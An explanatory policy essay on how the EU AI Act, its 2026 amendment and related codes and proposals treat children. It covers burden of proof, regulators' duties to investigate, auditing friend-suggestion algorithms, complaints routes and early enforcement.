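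Besides a ban on nudifying AI, the signatories wanted lawmakers to exclude children's data from a new Article 4a on correcting bias, keep the registration and transparency duties, and keep the original timetable for systems "likely to interact with or impact children". The letter, with the slogan "make children the exception", thus used the broad wording of 2021 again, this time to define an exception to a delay.

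### What lawmakers changed in 2026

Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The amendment delays the high-risk rules and makes no exception for children. The rules for the uses in Annex III, including education, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as toys will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

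The European Parliament and Council of the European Union said they delayed the requirements because the technical standards, which tell companies how to meet them, were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They argue in the recitals that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. EDRi and eight partners replied in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the EU should have dealt with these problems through timely guidance and better-funded authorities. 5Rights Foundation objected that the delay leaves children exposed in education, healthcare, justice and law enforcement.

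The lawmakers' argument is fairly strong for providers, and would have applied equally to makers of systems that affect children, who lack the same standards. It is weaker for Article 27, which lawmakers also postponed, because a school doesn't need a technical standard to write down which pupils a system will affect and how it might harm them.

The delay also matters after 2027. A high-risk system that is on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. EDRi warned that this gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this probably covers exam software for state schools, but a private school could keep using an exempt system indefinitely.

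The coalition got most of what it wanted on registration. The Commission had proposed that providers who exempt themselves under Article 6(3) should no longer have to register. Lawmakers kept the duty but shortened the entry, removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. A parents' group could still find out that a company considers its admissions software exempt, but would have to ask an authority to look into why. 5Rights claims some of the credit and acknowledges that many other organisations made the same demand. Lawmakers also cut the extra time for existing systems to mark AI-generated content from the proposed six months to four.

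Article 4a lets companies and public bodies use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI systems, with no exclusion for children. 5Rights called this a loophole in children's right to privacy. Its summary, that personal data "can now be processed" for this purpose, makes the change sound newer than it is, because the 2024 Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this. The amendment extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

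A company may use this data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must also protect the data, keep it from third parties and delete it afterwards. EDRi doubts that this is enough, because advanced AI can re-identify people even after their names have been removed from the data, and because authorities supervise ordinary systems much less closely than high-risk ones.

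Excluding children's data completely, as the coalition wanted, would also have made bias harder to detect in the systems that affect children most. For example, a provider may need to know which pupils are dyslexic or from an ethnic minority to find out whether exam software gives them lower marks. The coalition had a better case against the extension to ordinary systems, where the Act does not require anyone to look for bias.

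The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". AI in a toy is high-risk if it is a safety component and the toy needs an independent safety check before sale. Under the new definition, AI has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that only provides users with convenience or help unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still does.

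A language model that makes a doll talk has no safety function, so its status depends on what happens when it fails. The model should qualify if a fault could make the doll tell a child to touch a hot stove. It probably does not qualify if a lonely child becomes dependent on a doll that works as designed, because nothing has failed. The original definition had a similar gap, but the new one makes it easier for manufacturers to describe a feature as a mere convenience.

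According to 5Rights, some lawmakers wanted to take toys out of the high-risk class. Toys stayed in, but the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well. Toys are among the products it must consider.

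## Who must prove harm, and who must investigate

A child can invoke a ban on exploitative AI only after noticing that AI is involved. In its December 2021 position paper, 5Rights Foundation observed that many children do not know an algorithm could have chosen a "suggested friend". A child who suspects the algorithm still has to show that it caused the harm, and the company holds most of the evidence. In the coalition's appeal of April 2023, 5Rights added that children are less able than adults to start a complaint or see it through. The coalition therefore wanted companies to prove that they complied with the ban, and regulators to investigate without waiting for a victim.

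5Rights' argument is right about children, but its claim that the burden of proof "remains on the victims" for everything outside the high-risk class describes the draft law loosely. The Commission's draft made a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems, responsible for establishing a breach. A child would have had to prove harm only when suing for compensation, which the draft did not regulate. In practice, though, an authority with a small staff might not open a case until someone brought it evidence, so much of the work could still fall on victims and their parents.

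### The changes 5Rights drafted

A new Article 65(1a) would have applied the precautionary principle to every system likely to interact with children or affect them. 5Rights used a definition from UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, requiring people to act to avoid or reduce unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". An authority could then have restricted a video app on early evidence that it damages children's sleep, without waiting years for firm proof. 5Rights did not specify how strong the evidence had to be, so companies could have objected that almost any new product would meet the test.

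Under 5Rights' wording of Article 65(2), once an authority had sufficient reason to think that a system exploited children's vulnerabilities or violated their rights, "intentionally or unintentionally", it would have had to investigate, and the burden of demonstrating compliance would have fallen on the operator. The operator would also have had to give access to its staff, documents, internal messages, code and data samples. The authority could have extended any correction to other products with a similar aim, design or impact.

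The word "operator" was a weak point because the Act uses it for deployers, importers and distributors as well as providers, as the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke show. As a deployer, a school could have had to prove that software was legal without ever having seen its code.

5Rights wanted the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, to issue guidance under Article 58 on children's rights and minimum standards for evaluating automated decisions. Investigators would then have had shared criteria, and companies would have known what to expect.

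Of the eight amendments the coalition backed in its March 2023 letter, published by 5Rights, two concerned the precautionary principle (2710 and 2711), two the burden of proof (2712 and 2713), and two standards from the Board (208 and 2548). The coalition no longer mentioned the "proactive duty to investigate" it had requested in the 5Rights letter of May 2022. By June, in a statement published by Eurochild, it asked only that the burden of proof "consider children's needs". It had probably concluded that it could not get the burden of proof fully reversed.

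### Auditing friend suggestions in four steps

Rebekah Tromble's four-step audit was meant to provide a method for carrying out the duty to investigate. The 5Rights position paper names automated friend suggestions as one of the dangers but does not apply the audit to them. It reports that 75% of the most popular social networks suggested friends based on users' data profiles, regardless of age, and that predators had been able to contact children through these suggestions. An authority might, for example, investigate why a network suggested a 12-year-old girl to a 40-year-old stranger.

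Investigators examine the designers' goals by asking what problem they wanted to solve, what result they intended, who took part in the decisions and how the goals changed. Interviews and internal documents might show that the team's only target was the number of new connections, or that an employee warned about adults finding children and managers launched the feature anyway. The ban also covers unintended effects, but under Article 99 intention and negligence affect the size of a fine.

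Investigators ask which variables the designers wanted, which they replaced with proxies, and which datasets they used for training and testing. They also examine the code and a sample of the data. They might find that the system matches people by shared contacts, location and the profiles they view, but ignores age, although the company asks every user for a date of birth. The system could then suggest more children to a man because he looks at many children's profiles. Training on past friend requests could make this worse, because the system would count a predator's request as a success if a child accepted it.

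Questions about **model selection and execution (instructions)** cover what the model optimises, how it weighs each variable, what its designers assumed, and when they tested or changed it. Investigators could set up two test accounts that differ only in the user's stated age, say 13 and 40, and compare the suggestions each receives. If the 40-year-old's account is shown as many children as the 13-year-old's, the model makes no allowance for age. The test could also show whether a simple limit on suggestions between adults and children would remove most of the risk.

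**Outputs and outcomes (impact).** Investigators first look at how the company judges the feature, including whether it counts suggestions between adults and children and who can order a change. They then use surveys, interviews and controlled studies to learn how the feature affects users. Children might say they trusted the stranger because the network had recommended him. Lastly, investigators consider society as a whole, including whether a correction would harm anyone else. A strict age limit, for example, might make it harder for a teenager to find an adult cousin.

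5Rights notes that harm is likely to show first in the outcomes, while the other three steps explain how it arose. An investigation would therefore often start with the outcomes, perhaps a series of police reports, and work backwards. It would need social scientists as well as programmers. 5Rights also expects companies to claim commercial secrecy, and wants regulators to examine genuinely sensitive material in private. 5Rights Foundation's *Shedding light on AI* (2022) sets out almost the same method, using British law instead of EU law.

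An audit like this could prove that a feature is dangerous without proving that it breaks Article 5(1)(b). The authority would still have to show that the suggestions exploit the girl's age and distort her behaviour. Suggesting a stranger may not be enough. The case would be stronger if the network presented him as someone she probably knew and children her age tended to believe it.

### What the final Act requires of authorities

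Article 79 of the final Act replaced the draft Article 65. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate a system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must pay "particular attention" to systems that present a risk to vulnerable groups. The duty to evaluate was already in the Commission's draft, so only the attention to vulnerable groups is new. Parliament's position of June 2023 appears to have gone further, with a duty to investigate that was close to 5Rights' wording but covered vulnerable groups in general. If so, the phrase in Article 79 is probably what remained of that duty after the negotiations.

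An authority that finds a breach must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object, but only 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's prohibitions. The operator must make the correction wherever it sells the system in the EU. The article does not extend corrections to similar products, although 5Rights had wanted it to.

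Article 79 neither reverses the burden of proof nor mentions the precautionary principle. An authority can act on a risk without proof of harm, but it has to establish that the risk exists.

The Act also gives authorities less access to evidence than 5Rights proposed. It requires operators to "cooperate as necessary" but omits 5Rights' list of staff, messages and code. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* says authorities can access documentation, data sets and source code, but the Act grants its special access to data sets and code only for high-risk systems. For friend suggestions or a companion chatbot, an authority must rely on the general powers in EU product law.

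Article 77 is also limited to high-risk systems. In its 2024 form, it lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and ask the market surveillance authority to test a system if the documents are insufficient. A children's ombudsman could use this power to check exam software, but not a chatbot, and only if the member state counts the ombudsman among these bodies. Pelastakaa Lapset complained that Finland had left out its authority for children's rights, an omission that would deny the authority this power.

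The AI Board has no specific task concerning children. The Commission's guidelines on the bans fill part of that gap, but they explain the law rather than how to audit a system. In Oxford CCAI's *Roundtable at 5Rights IGF Panel*, researchers on child-centred AI point to a need to specify vulnerability and significant harm more clearly. Otherwise, a company and an authority can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether the ban applies.

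### Complaints without a victim

The Act's complaints procedure comes closer to the coalition's aims. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so 5Rights could itself test a chatbot and report the results without involving any child. But authorities need only take complaints "into account" in their work, and the article gives nobody a right to an investigation. The fines in Article 99 do not compensate the child. For compensation, the European Commission's *Recital 170* points to existing remedies in EU and national law.

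Complaints about AI on the largest platforms now go to the European Commission's AI Office. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the 2026 amendment gave the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems within platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Office would probably handle the friend-suggestion case. Under the amended Act, it can also carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which gives it stronger means of obtaining evidence than Article 79's requirement to "cooperate as necessary".

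The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to give their names, the country concerned and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. A 12-year-old is unlikely to manage this alone. A separate channel accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. This channel may be more useful for cases about children, because employees know what the designers intended and which warnings they ignored.

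### The case against reversing the burden of proof

The main legal objection to making companies prove their innocence is the size of the fines, which can reach 7% of turnover for breaking a ban. A company could be fined that heavily because the evidence was unclear. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in competition cases, where fines can be similarly heavy. Innocence would also be hard to prove, because no study can show that a chatbot harms none of its teenage users.

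Cost is another objection. A large platform can pay for controlled studies, but a five-person firm that makes a reading app cannot, and might exclude children instead. Article 99 reduces fines for small firms by applying the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but this would not reduce the cost of proof.

In its position paper, 5Rights dismisses the claim that regulation stifles innovation as "simply untrue", but offers no evidence. Its draft amendment is a better answer. It would have shifted the burden of proof only after an authority had sufficient reason for suspicion, and the change was in the article on corrections and withdrawals, not the one on fines. Lawmakers could have made a company prove compliance to keep its product on the market, while still requiring an authority to prove a breach before imposing a fine. That would have met most of the legal objection,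 though not the one about cost. 5Rights did not draw this distinction itself, and the coalition made the demand look more drastic than necessary by simply asking in its letters for the burden to move.

### Codes of practice and the KIDS Act

The question of who has to look for risks to children came up again in 2025, when the Commission was preparing a code of practice to tell developers of general-purpose AI models how they can meet their obligations under the Act. 5Rights Foundation's *The EU’s Code of Practice for General Purpose AI cannot abandon children* reports that the charity and more than 15 organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about the third draft. They urged the Commission not to sideline fundamental rights and the protection of children. 5Rights argued that companies will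 not reduce risks they do not have to recognise.

The final code of July 2025 did little to meet this concern. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of these is specific to children. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds threats to fundamental rights to the risks that providers must address. These could include threats to children's rights, but a developer has to identify them first.

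For ordinary AI systems, Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may include assessing and preventing harm to vulnerable people. 5Rights has published its own Children & AI Design Code, which companies could adopt for this purpose, though the companies that worried the coalition are probably not the ones most willing to do so.

The EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, comes closest to the coalition's original demand. It would require online services, including AI chatbots, to show that they are safe for minors. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the objections about cost and proving a negative also apply here.

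### Enforcement so far

Article 79 did not apply until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* notes. Authorities therefore lacked the Act's main enforcement procedure for the first 18 months of the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission also says enforcement starts on 2 August, and warns that its success depends on member states designating authorities and giving them enough resources.

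The AI Office began with general-purpose models, sending their providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the rules' first test concerned incidents at AI laboratories. No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(b) on behalf of a child by early December 2026, although investigations can run for months before they become public.

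Private organisations went to court earlier. Leaders League's *TikTok and X are facing groundbreaking German class actions* (2025) reports that SOMI, a Dutch non-profit authorised to sue for consumers, brought class actions in Germany under data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. In Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany*, SOMI's lawyers accuse TikTok of deliberately manipulating young users through addictive design.

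Such suits spare individual children from having to bring a case, but the claimant still has to prove it. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) reports that the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a collective claim against X because non-material damage, such as distress, was not similar enough from person to person. The ruling concerned data protection and is open to appeal. If it stands, a collective claim for psychological harm to children could fail in Germany for the same reason.
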